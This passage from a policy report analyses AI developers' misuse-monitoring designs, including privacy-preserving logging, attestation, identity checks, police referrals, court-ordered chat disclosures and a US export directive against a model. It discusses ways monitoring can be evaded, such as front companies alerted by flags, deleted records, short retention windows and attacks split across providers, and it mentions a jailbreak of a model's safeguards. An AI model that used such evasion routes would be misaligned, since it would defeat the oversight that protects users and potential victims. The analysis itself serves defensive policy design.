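The actual loss is probably smaller because real requests overlap, and a developer could reduce it by storing everything from an account for a while after the first sign of trouble. Still, a drafter should ask for the sampling rate, or at least have an auditor check it, because a system with a very low rate could preserve privacy mainly by leaving most activity unmonitored.

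Anthropic's rolling window may give its software more data to analyze, but the announcement doesn't give the window's length. The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. If a bank could delete everything after two days, a nine-day attack would look like a series of short, unremarkable ones. EFS therefore needs a minimum retention period, as PSP has.

### How software can read data that staff cannot

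Encryption usually protects data in storage and on the network, but a program has to decrypt the data before it can analyse it. At that point, anyone with full control of the machine can normally copy the text. Letting customers hold the keys doesn't solve this by itself, because the monitoring software still needs either the key or the decrypted records.

One solution is confidential computing, which developers also want to use to protect model weights. The monitoring program runs in a part of the machine that the processor isolates, even from the provider's own administrators, and whose memory it encrypts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* calls this part a trusted execution environment.

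The customer also needs to know which program is running there. Otherwise, the provider could load one that copies everything. Remote attestation lets the customer check from a distance, typically in these steps:

1. When the protected environment starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.
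3. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version the customer has approved.
4. If both are correct, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.
5. The program decrypts the records, looks for patterns and sends out an alert.

If the provider changes the program, the hash no longer matches and the key server does not release the key. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents this combination of isolation and signed reports as a way to keep out the company that runs the servers and its employees. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a working example built on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, where attestation is part of how a user's app connects to the service.

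The same technique can protect the developer's model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting customer data and protecting the model as two aspects of one design. It considers both AI chips with built-in support for a protected environment and designs that connect the AI chip to such an environment on the main processor. A developer that builds this infrastructure to hide its weights from a cloud company could use much of it to hide customers' prompts from its own staff.

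Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions confidential computing in the announcement of its monitoring system. OpenAI left the technical details to a white paper, and Anthropic's announcement focuses on who controls the storage and keys. Wells Fargo says in a testimonial in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Before relying on this arrangement, a buyer should ask which machine the detection software decrypts the text on and who can log in to it.

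OpenAI is at least exploring stronger technical guarantees, and its Private Stack team builds infrastructure for them. Tetali, who leads the team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support safety monitoring without routine human access, and give customers guarantees that are easier to audit than a policy. The remaining challenges Tetali lists include trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates.

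The hardware is vulnerable to physical attacks, and the provider or its cloud partner controls the building that houses it. The method therefore protects better against a curious employee than against a provider that sets out to defeat its own system.

### A stolen login at a bank

Suppose a criminal steals a bank analyst's login to the bank's account with an AI developer. For nine nights, the criminal uses the account to look for weaknesses in the network of a company that processes the bank's payments. No single request looks bad enough for a classifier to block. During the day, the analyst uses the same account to summarise documents about a confidential takeover.

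If the provider keeps everything for 30 days, its software can compare activity at night with activity during the day and detect the change. An investigator can then open the records, see the payment company's name and compare the attacker's methods with those of known criminals. The provider can warn the payment company directly and ask the bank to reset the login. But the investigator may also see the takeover documents, and an intruder at the provider could steal them.

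With plain ZDR, the provider no longer has the text of each night's requests by morning. It may still have usage statistics that show activity at odd hours, but it can't tell from these whether the user was a criminal or an analyst working late. If the bank keeps no logs of its own, nobody can later find out what the criminal asked for or which company to warn.

With PSP, OpenAI's software writes selected exchanges to the bank's storage and later examines them together. If it detects the attack, OpenAI's staff receive only a category and a severity, such as "cyber misuse, high". They can restrict the account immediately, even if nobody at the bank is available. The bank receives the full alert, opens the records and finds that the analyst wasn't working on those nights.

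EFS looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials and of attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, and flags them to the bank. The bank's security team knows things Anthropic doesn't, such as when the analyst is on holiday, and can reset the login within minutes. But if a flag arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the criminal can use the login for three more nights. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a deadline for customers to respond or what happens if they ignore a flag.

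Under both new systems, the payment company depends on the bank to warn it. The bank may hesitate, since it would have to admit that a criminal used its account. A provider's contract should therefore require customers either to warn affected outsiders soon after confirming an attack or to give the provider the target's name so the provider can send the warning.

The new systems also create work for the customer, who now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Suppose the bank has 20,000 employees and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of them each day. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the 100 false alarms would take about 17 hours a day, enough to occupy two full-time analysts. If the rate were 0.05%, the review would take less than two hours a day.

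Storage is likely to be much cheaper. If those employees made a million requests a day, averaging 20 kilobytes each, 30 days of records would come to 600 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte, storing them would cost $12 a month. Long agent sessions and data-transfer fees would add to this, but a large bank would still spend far more on the people who read the alerts, and a small firm may have nobody to read them.

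### Acting on a category label

OpenAI believes it can enforce its rules using only a narrow signal. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, contrasts this with Anthropic's original rule. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep that content and the provider to keep only the alert.

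A label is enough to justify steps that are easy to reverse. If OpenAI sees a severe cyber alert, it can ask for a new login, lower a quota or pause one project while the bank investigates. Banning the whole bank on the label alone would be reckless, because the bank's own security testers could trigger the same alert as the thief.

The label would be much more useful if the provider also knew whether the alert concerns one login or many, whether the project has approval for security testing and whether the customer has responded. Customers could also report whether each alert was correct. That would reveal almost nothing about the content, but would let the provider count its false alarms, which it otherwise learns about mainly from appeals.

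The signal should stay small enough that it can't carry customers' secrets. An alert with ten possible categories and four levels of severity would have 40 possible values and convey at most 5.3 bits of information. A hundred such alerts a day could carry only about 67 bytes, roughly a short sentence, while a free-text field could carry a whole document. A policy should fix the list of permitted values and require notice before the provider expands it.

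Labels are least useful when an attack involves several customers, as when a criminal moves from one victim's stolen API keys to the next. If each victim's records are stored separately under separate encryption keys, software that examines one customer at a time can detect only part of the campaign. The provider could compare the timing and category of alerts from different customers, but similar alerts are weaker evidence of a shared campaign than the same malware or target appearing in each customer's records. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks PSP should address, but does not explain in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' accounts.

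### When the customer is the attacker

Sending flags to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. But if a criminal group sets up a front company and gets approval for EFS, the flag warns the group that it has been detected. The group could then change its methods or move to another provider. Real-time classifiers would still block some requests, and eligibility checks make a front company less likely to be approved. But Anthropic also needs a way to act without relying on the customer's review, such as restricting the account automatically when a flag reaches a set severity level.

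PSP handles this case better because OpenAI gets the category and severity whatever the customer does, so it can suspend a front company that never answers an alert. But the evidence is in storage that the customer controls, so a dishonest customer could delete the records or withdraw the decryption key before an investigator or a court asks for them.

The index OpenAI keeps should let it notice when a record is missing. A policy should treat missing records or a withdrawn key as grounds for suspending access, after a short grace period for technical faults. For the most serious categories, the provider could also require the customer to keep a sealed copy that neither side can delete alone.

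OpenAI can apply Safety Retention to a customer it suspects of misuse, but it must give written notice first. The notice protects honest customers from secret changes to their terms, but it also gives dishonest ones time to stop or leave. Safety Retention is therefore more useful for preventing misuse than for gathering evidence of past misuse.

A more ordinary problem is an employee who misuses the model without the customer's knowledge. If that employee also manages the alert queue, the alert may never reach anyone else. The customer should send serious alerts to at least two people in different teams and keep a log of who closed each one.

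### Checking that the systems work as promised

Gogia considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part. Customers can do some of the verification themselves. If the records are in their own cloud account, their access logs should show when the provider's software reads them and how much it takes. They can also run a simulated attack from an employee's account to check whether they receive an alert.

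A bank could test another part of the promise with bait of the kind McDaniel describes. It could put fake login details in some of its prompts and watch for anyone trying to use them. A single attempt would show that the details had leaked, although the bank would still have to work out where. A lack of attempts would be weaker evidence that nothing had leaked, because a careful thief may not use the details.

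These tests can't show whether the provider's software makes an extra copy while it processes the text. Remote attestation could, but only if someone has inspected the program behind the approved hash. Each software update also produces a new hash, so if the provider updated its monitor every week, customers would have to approve 52 versions a year, and few would examine them. It would be more practical for the provider to record every version in a public log that it can't rewrite, and for an independent reviewer to inspect the code for all customers.

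OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, gives Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a role in evaluating its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Embedded assessors could run the same simulated campaigns against a system with full 30-day logs and against PSP, then publish the difference in how many each caught and how quickly. Anthropic could commission the same comparison for EFS before it ends temporary ZDR.

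## Monitoring individuals: identity checks, human review, police and courts

Zero data retention, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are for business customers. Someone with a personal ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini account is covered only by the developer's consumer policy. That includes independent security researchers, whose chat histories may describe unpatched flaws.

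### What developers keep from personal accounts

The table draws on OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying Q&A, as of May 2026. OpenAI's general consumer FAQ gives the same 30-day deletion period as its European policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
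| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion |
| After deletion by the user | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period on its retention page | 72 hours |
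| Flagged chats or banned accounts | Longer, with no stated limit | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 | Longer if needed against abuse, with no stated limit |
| Chats used to improve models | No fixed period for de-identified copies | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats, disconnected from the account |

Only Anthropic gives a specific limit on how long it keeps flagged chats. But it can keep the classifier scores longer than the text, so for five years it could hold a record that a classifier flagged someone without the chat needed to check whether the classifier was right.

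Most flagged chats, like most blocked requests, are probably harmless. At the earlier example's rate of 100,000 false alarms a day, a developer that kept each flagged chat for two years would hold about 73 million harmless ones at any time, a disproportionate number of them from malware researchers. It would be fairer to delete both the chat and its score soon after a reviewer clears the chat.

Google is the most explicit about human review. Its reviewers, who include contractors, read some chats to improve its services and to deal with violations of its terms. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. If users turn off the Keep Activity setting, reviewers won't read their future chats to improve the service unless the users submit feedback. Reviewers may still read chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

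OpenAI's policy allows it to monitor any content on its platforms for misuse, but doesn't distinguish between monitoring by software and by staff. Anthropic's retention page doesn't cover when staff may read a chat. A drafter should specify which staff can open a chat, what has to happen before they can, and whether the system records each access.

### What identity checks add

According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI's vetting of individuals who want its more permissive cyber models includes a government ID check, "know your customer" checks like those banks use, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI runs the vetting through Persona.

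Anthropic also uses Persona and may ask for verification when someone uses certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The same applies to someone verifying an organisation, who must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. As the data controller, Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it. But Anthropic's help page gives no retention period, and Persona refers users to the business that requested the check. OpenAI's European policy sets no specific period for identity documents either. A developer could delete the images after the appeal period ends and keep only the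 result and date of the check.

In February 2026, researchers alleged that Persona had left the code for a government identity platform exposed online. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports their claims that selfies can end up in face lists stored for up to three years, and that the platform can send suspicious-activity reports to US and Canadian financial-crime authorities. These claims are mostly about what the software can do, and longform.social notes that nobody has confirmed that data from OpenAI's identity checks flows directly into such reports. The reported exposure was of code, not applicants' documents.

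A breach of the verification records would do more lasting harm than a password leak, because victims can't change their faces. The thief could also get names, dates of birth and images of passports or driving licences. If the records showed whom OpenAI had approved, they would also identify people whose accounts give access to hacking tools. Those people could face identity fraud or blackmail, even though a hardware key would still protect their accounts from ordinary login attempts.

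These risks could discourage legitimate researchers from applying. Someone who publishes under a pseudonym or investigates a government's spyware has good reason not to link a passport to a record of their work. OpenAI may vet a large firm instead of its individual employees, but independent researchers don't have that option.

The size of this chilling effect is unknown. Individual complaints show that the process can be frustrating, but they don't establish that it deters many researchers. For example, in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April describes being refused on a new account after passing Persona's check. Researchers who give up may switch to unmonitored open-weight models. A developer could help measure the effect by publishing how many applicants abandon the process at the identity check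 and by surveying some of them.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Developers also have to decide when to tell the police about a user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

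O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral.

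*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity. Some wanted to contact the police, but its leaders decided against it. If the report is right, better detection of the first account would have made little difference, because employees had already seen the warning signs.

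After the ban, the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. OpenAI found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

By the time O'Leary wrote, OpenAI had changed its referral criteria. Staff can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary said OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new rules. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

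A looser rule for reporting users to the police flags more dangerous people but also more harmless ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer has a billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A rule that flags 90 of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users would produce about 10,000 mistaken reports. Some of the people wrongly reported would be novelists, and others would be in a mental-health crisis, when a police visit could be dangerous. OpenAI should therefore publish how many reports it makes to the police and, if the police will share this, how many proved useful.

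O'Leary's letter covers violence. A cybersecurity policy needs its own referral rule, because someone preparing to shut down a hospital's computers may never express a wish to hurt anyone. Developers could refer a case to the police when they have evidence of a real break-in or of preparations to attack an essential service. Either way, they should also warn the target, which can often act sooner than the police.

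Police can also request chats on their own initiative. Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, explains in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that in Canada an officer with reasonable grounds to suspect an offence can require a company to preserve data without first going to a judge. To obtain the data, police generally need a judicial order, which requires stronger grounds. Lee sees a strong argument that Canada's constitution protects the content of chats, but knows of no appeal court that has directly decided the question.

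A developer can bypass that judicial check by volunteering information. OpenAI's European policy lets the company share personal data with authorities, in compliance with the law, if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms or the law. Read literally, this could cover a minor breach of the terms. A narrower policy would reserve voluntary disclosure for serious harm and require a senior employee to record the reason.

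#### The dispute over the shooter's chats

OpenAI later resisted handing over records of the case. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California, and the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner had separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a court to review that order.

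On 3 December, a US judge refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chats sealed in the California lawsuits. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge ordered their release on 8 December with narrow redactions, including advice on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The chats are also evidence in a negligence case against OpenAI, so the company had its own reasons to want them sealed.

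OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT. Another court could decide that it does, but until then, developers shouldn't tell users that this law protects their chats.

### How a copyright case reached private chats

Courts can also demand the chats of people who have nothing to do with a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, and a district judge upheld the order on 26 June (dates from Gülen (2025), *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*).

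The order covered consumer ChatGPT and API content, including chats that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company's duty to keep such content indefinitely ended on 26 September. For about four and a half months, a deleted chat could disappear from the user's history but remain on OpenAI's systems. In October, OpenAI said the Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep a specific set of data from April to September.

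The Times also wanted to search chats for copies of its articles in ChatGPT's answers. According to The Decoder (2025), the newspaper originally sought 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later objected to producing the whole sample, arguing that 99.99% of the chats (all but about 2,000) had nothing to do with the case. It proposed searching the sample for relevant chats and handing over only the results.

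The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It didn't affect API customers or users of ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Business plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so the people affected were those with personal accounts.

On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused to reconsider in December. She found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since the company would first de-identify the chats and a protective order would restrict their use. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026 and found that Wang had adequately balanced privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized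 ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* adds that OpenAI's proposal to search the logs first also failed.

OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs. Anthropic says it agreed to produce five million conversations in separate litigation.

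De-identification only reduces the harm. A chat without a name may still mention the user's town, employer and illness, which together could identify them. In its court objection, OpenAI (2025) cited a law review article on the "surprising failure of anonymization". The same problem affects the de-identified chats that Anthropic keeps for training and the reviewed chats that Google disconnects from accounts. A security researcher's chat could be especially easy to trace if the researcher later publishes the flaw it describes.

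### Whether the answer is to keep less

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. This is the principle of data minimisation, which also means keeping data no longer than necessary. It is the surest protection against theft and demands for old records, because chats that the developer has already deleted can't be stolen or handed over.

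In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI argues that outsiders shouldn't get such chats in bulk, describing them as among the most sensitive information in people's digital lives. Their sensitivity is also a good argument for Kriger's position. Monitoring requires some records, but 30 days of logs are normally enough for OpenAI to monitor API customers. Keeping chats for years is mainly a convenience for users who want their history, and a developer could offer everyone else automatic deletion after 30 days.

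The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial counterparts investigated ChatGPT as it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In findings published in May 2026 and summarised by DWW, they concluded that OpenAI had launched the product without rules for deleting data and had given people inadequate means to access, correct or delete their information. OpenAI made changes during the investigation and promised more, along with quarterly progress reports.

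British Columbia's privacy commissioner took part in that investigation and later ordered OpenAI to produce the Tumbler Ridge documents. A developer could meet both demands by deleting most flagged chats on schedule but keeping a short record of who reviewed each case, which rule they applied and why they did or didn't call the police.

#### Monitoring that spreads to other purposes

A common objection to surveillance is that a system built for one purpose soon serves others. OpenAI's European policy already allows the company to use the same chats to detect misuse, estimate a user's age, train models and, for users of its cheaper plans who consent, personalise advertising. In the Times case, ordinary users' chats also became possible evidence in a copyright dispute.

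These examples don't prove that misuse monitoring caused the other uses. The advertising has its own consent rule, and a court ordered the disclosure to the Times against OpenAI's wishes. But once a developer has software to search everyone's chats for signs of hacking, it could search for something else with little extra work. A policy can limit this by listing the harms monitors may look for and requiring public notice before the developer adds another. It should also bar using cyber flags for advertising or other commercial purposes.

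OpenAI and Google justify much of their monitoring under European data-protection law by citing "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent but obliges the company to weigh its interests against the user's rights. Users can object to this processing, ask the company to provide a copy of their data or delete it, and complain to a regulator. These rights have limits, and OpenAI's policy allows it to keep data from banned accounts after a deletion request. The policies reflect the companies' own reading of the law, which a regulator could reject.

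### Studying use without reading individual chats

Developers can learn how people use a model without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio, which appears among the privacy topics in Anthropic's *Consumers* help section. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
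3. A model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups under broader topics.
4. The system removes groups that are too small, and analysts study the rest.

An analyst might learn that 4,000 people asked for help with a certain kind of scanning tool, but not who they were or what they wrote. A sudden rise in such requests could reveal a new form of misuse that the classifiers don't yet cover. The analyst could also find that a classifier regularly flags harmless activity, such as debugging a login page, and have the classifier corrected.

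Showing only large groups of users protects people with unusual requests, but it also hides rare attackers. If the system shows only groups with at least 1,000 users, for example, a criminal with eight accounts would either be in a group too small to appear or be mixed in with thousands of honest people who ask similar questions. To catch the criminal, the developer still needs monitoring that can follow individual accounts.

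Clio also can't protect the original chats. Software has to read them to produce the summaries, and as long as the developer keeps them, a thief could steal them or a court could order their release. The summaries may leak information too, if the model fails to remove a private detail or if everyone in a group works on the same secret project. If the developer keeps a link from each group to its members' accounts, investigators can follow up on a suspicious group, but analysts could also use the link to read a named person's chats. Following that link should require the same approval as opening a chat.

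## Working with governments before and after release

Police and courts ask developers for records about particular people. Security agencies want early access to new models, warnings about attackers and details of software flaws. Until June 2026, American developers provided these mostly under voluntary agreements. Then the US Commerce Department used export law against Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide.

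### What developers share

CAISI is the US government's main contact for companies that want a model tested. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that CAISI would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for these tests, which lets officials measure what someone could do with the model after stealing or jailbreaking it. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

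UK AISI also tests models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) describes AISI's role as voluntary but more institutionalised than the American arrangement. Before Fable's launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. A policy should let governments test models both with and without safeguards, because tests without safeguards don't show how likely the safeguards are to fail.

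Developers also share threat intelligence. In June, Anthropic promised to give US agencies its threat reports before publishing them. Advance copies help agencies prepare, but they come too late for the victims of an attack that takes two or three hours. Developers therefore need a separate channel for live warnings with indicators of compromise.

Warnings between companies matter because an attacker who divides the work among several developers' models, as in the earlier example of 40 requests, can look harmless to each developer. OpenAI's April action plan named the Frontier Model Forum as one place to share information about patterns of abuse. Developers can't simply pool their customers' prompts because of privacy and competition concerns, but they could share technical details of confirmed attackers and ask each other to search for matches. A drafter should specify how soon after a ban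 the developer will send such a warning.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same software, confirm which findings are real, and decide which repairs come first. It could relieve maintainers who receive more AI-generated reports than they can handle. But a central list of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for attackers, so the clearinghouse should keep technical details only until each flaw is repaired.

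The order also gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government systems and spies on foreign ones, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". This label is separate from Anthropic's "Covered Models". A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who get access next.

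The 30-day government preview comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. Astra was released 27 days after the first warning, which is less time than one full preview. Anthropic estimates that defenders have a head start of 6 to 12 months, and a 30-day preview would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it. A shorter preview would be enough for a model that CAISI had already tested during training.

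The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government and sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

The White House said in early August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, and officials share them with developers only "as appropriate". The framework itself isn't classified, but on the day several large companies went to Washington to review a draft, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it remained so in mid-October.

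### How Fable 5 went offline worldwide

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
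| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners but leaves Fable 5 restricted |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Some news aggregators wrongly date the model's return to 18 June. On that day, four House members from both parties referred to its "continued unavailability" in a letter to the Commerce Department.

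The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have kept out all foreign nationals, because an address can suggest a user's location but not their nationality. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one API key may serve a company's entire staff, its contractors and its automated agents. If the model had 10 million users in the United States and 800,000 were foreign nationals, a check that missed 1% of those 800,000 would still let in 8,000 people whom the directive barred. Commerce had threatened criminal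 as well as civil penalties, so Anthropic had good reason to turn the models off for everyone.

#### The government's reasons

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Freifeld and Shepardson reported this from a copy of the letter in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was the Amazon researchers' report that they had got past Fable's safeguards.

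Officials also said they had lost trust in Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the problem. A source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in the first call and had only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

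Fox Business also reports that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new executive order. But the order was ten days old when Commerce acted, and its framework wasn't due until August. Freifeld and Shepardson cite a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable and had received government approval to release it. If so, the approval didn't protect Anthropic. Informal approval from one set of officials doesn't bind another, so a developer should ask for any clearance in writing, with the name of the office that gave it.

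#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a jailbreak of this kind would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

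The government's best argument is that it needed to act quickly. When officials hear that someone has bypassed the safeguards of a powerful hacking model, they can't know at first how broadly the method works. If it had been universal, attackers could have broken into many networks during a week of discussion. That risk would have made a short emergency restriction defensible.

Nineteen days offline is harder to justify on the published evidence. Attackers could get the same help from models that stayed on the market, while defenders lost Fable altogether. The restriction also matched the risk poorly. It barred a British hospital's security team, but would have let an American criminal keep using the model if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The government may have had classified evidence that would change this judgement. But the main safeguard change Anthropic described before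 the restriction ended was a classifier aimed at the reported technique, which suggests the technical concern was narrow.

#### An export law used in a new way

Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to send Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It describes the letter to Anthropic as unprecedented in breadth because the letter covered all foreign nationals everywhere.

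The legal basis is uncertain. Export-control experts told Freifeld and Shepardson that customers use these models remotely, and that the regulations don't control remote access. Four House members asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and who could restore access.

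S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House hearing there had been no interagency review because such letters don't require one. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, naming CAISI as the body that does such assessments. These answers don't explain what changed between the government's tests before the launch and the letter three days after it.

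#### Partial clearance and four promises

Senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. The clearance of 26 June reversed only part of the directive. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in his letter and didn't mention any change for Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use Mythos again. For a few days, Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, was available while the more restricted Fable was not. This makes sense if officials trusted the selected users more than Fable's filters.

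When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

1. It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to help test them.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, let them test the new safeguards, and join the clearinghouse.
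3. It will provide teams and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

The second promise would have been the most useful in June, but it sets no deadline beyond "quickly". Anthropic could make it firmer by promising a first notice within hours and a technical comparison with other models within a few days. Under the first promise, Anthropic still seems to decide which models count as a material advance. None of the four promises covers what happens if officials test a model and object to its release. Anthropic wants regulation to settle such questions, with the same rules for every frontier developer.

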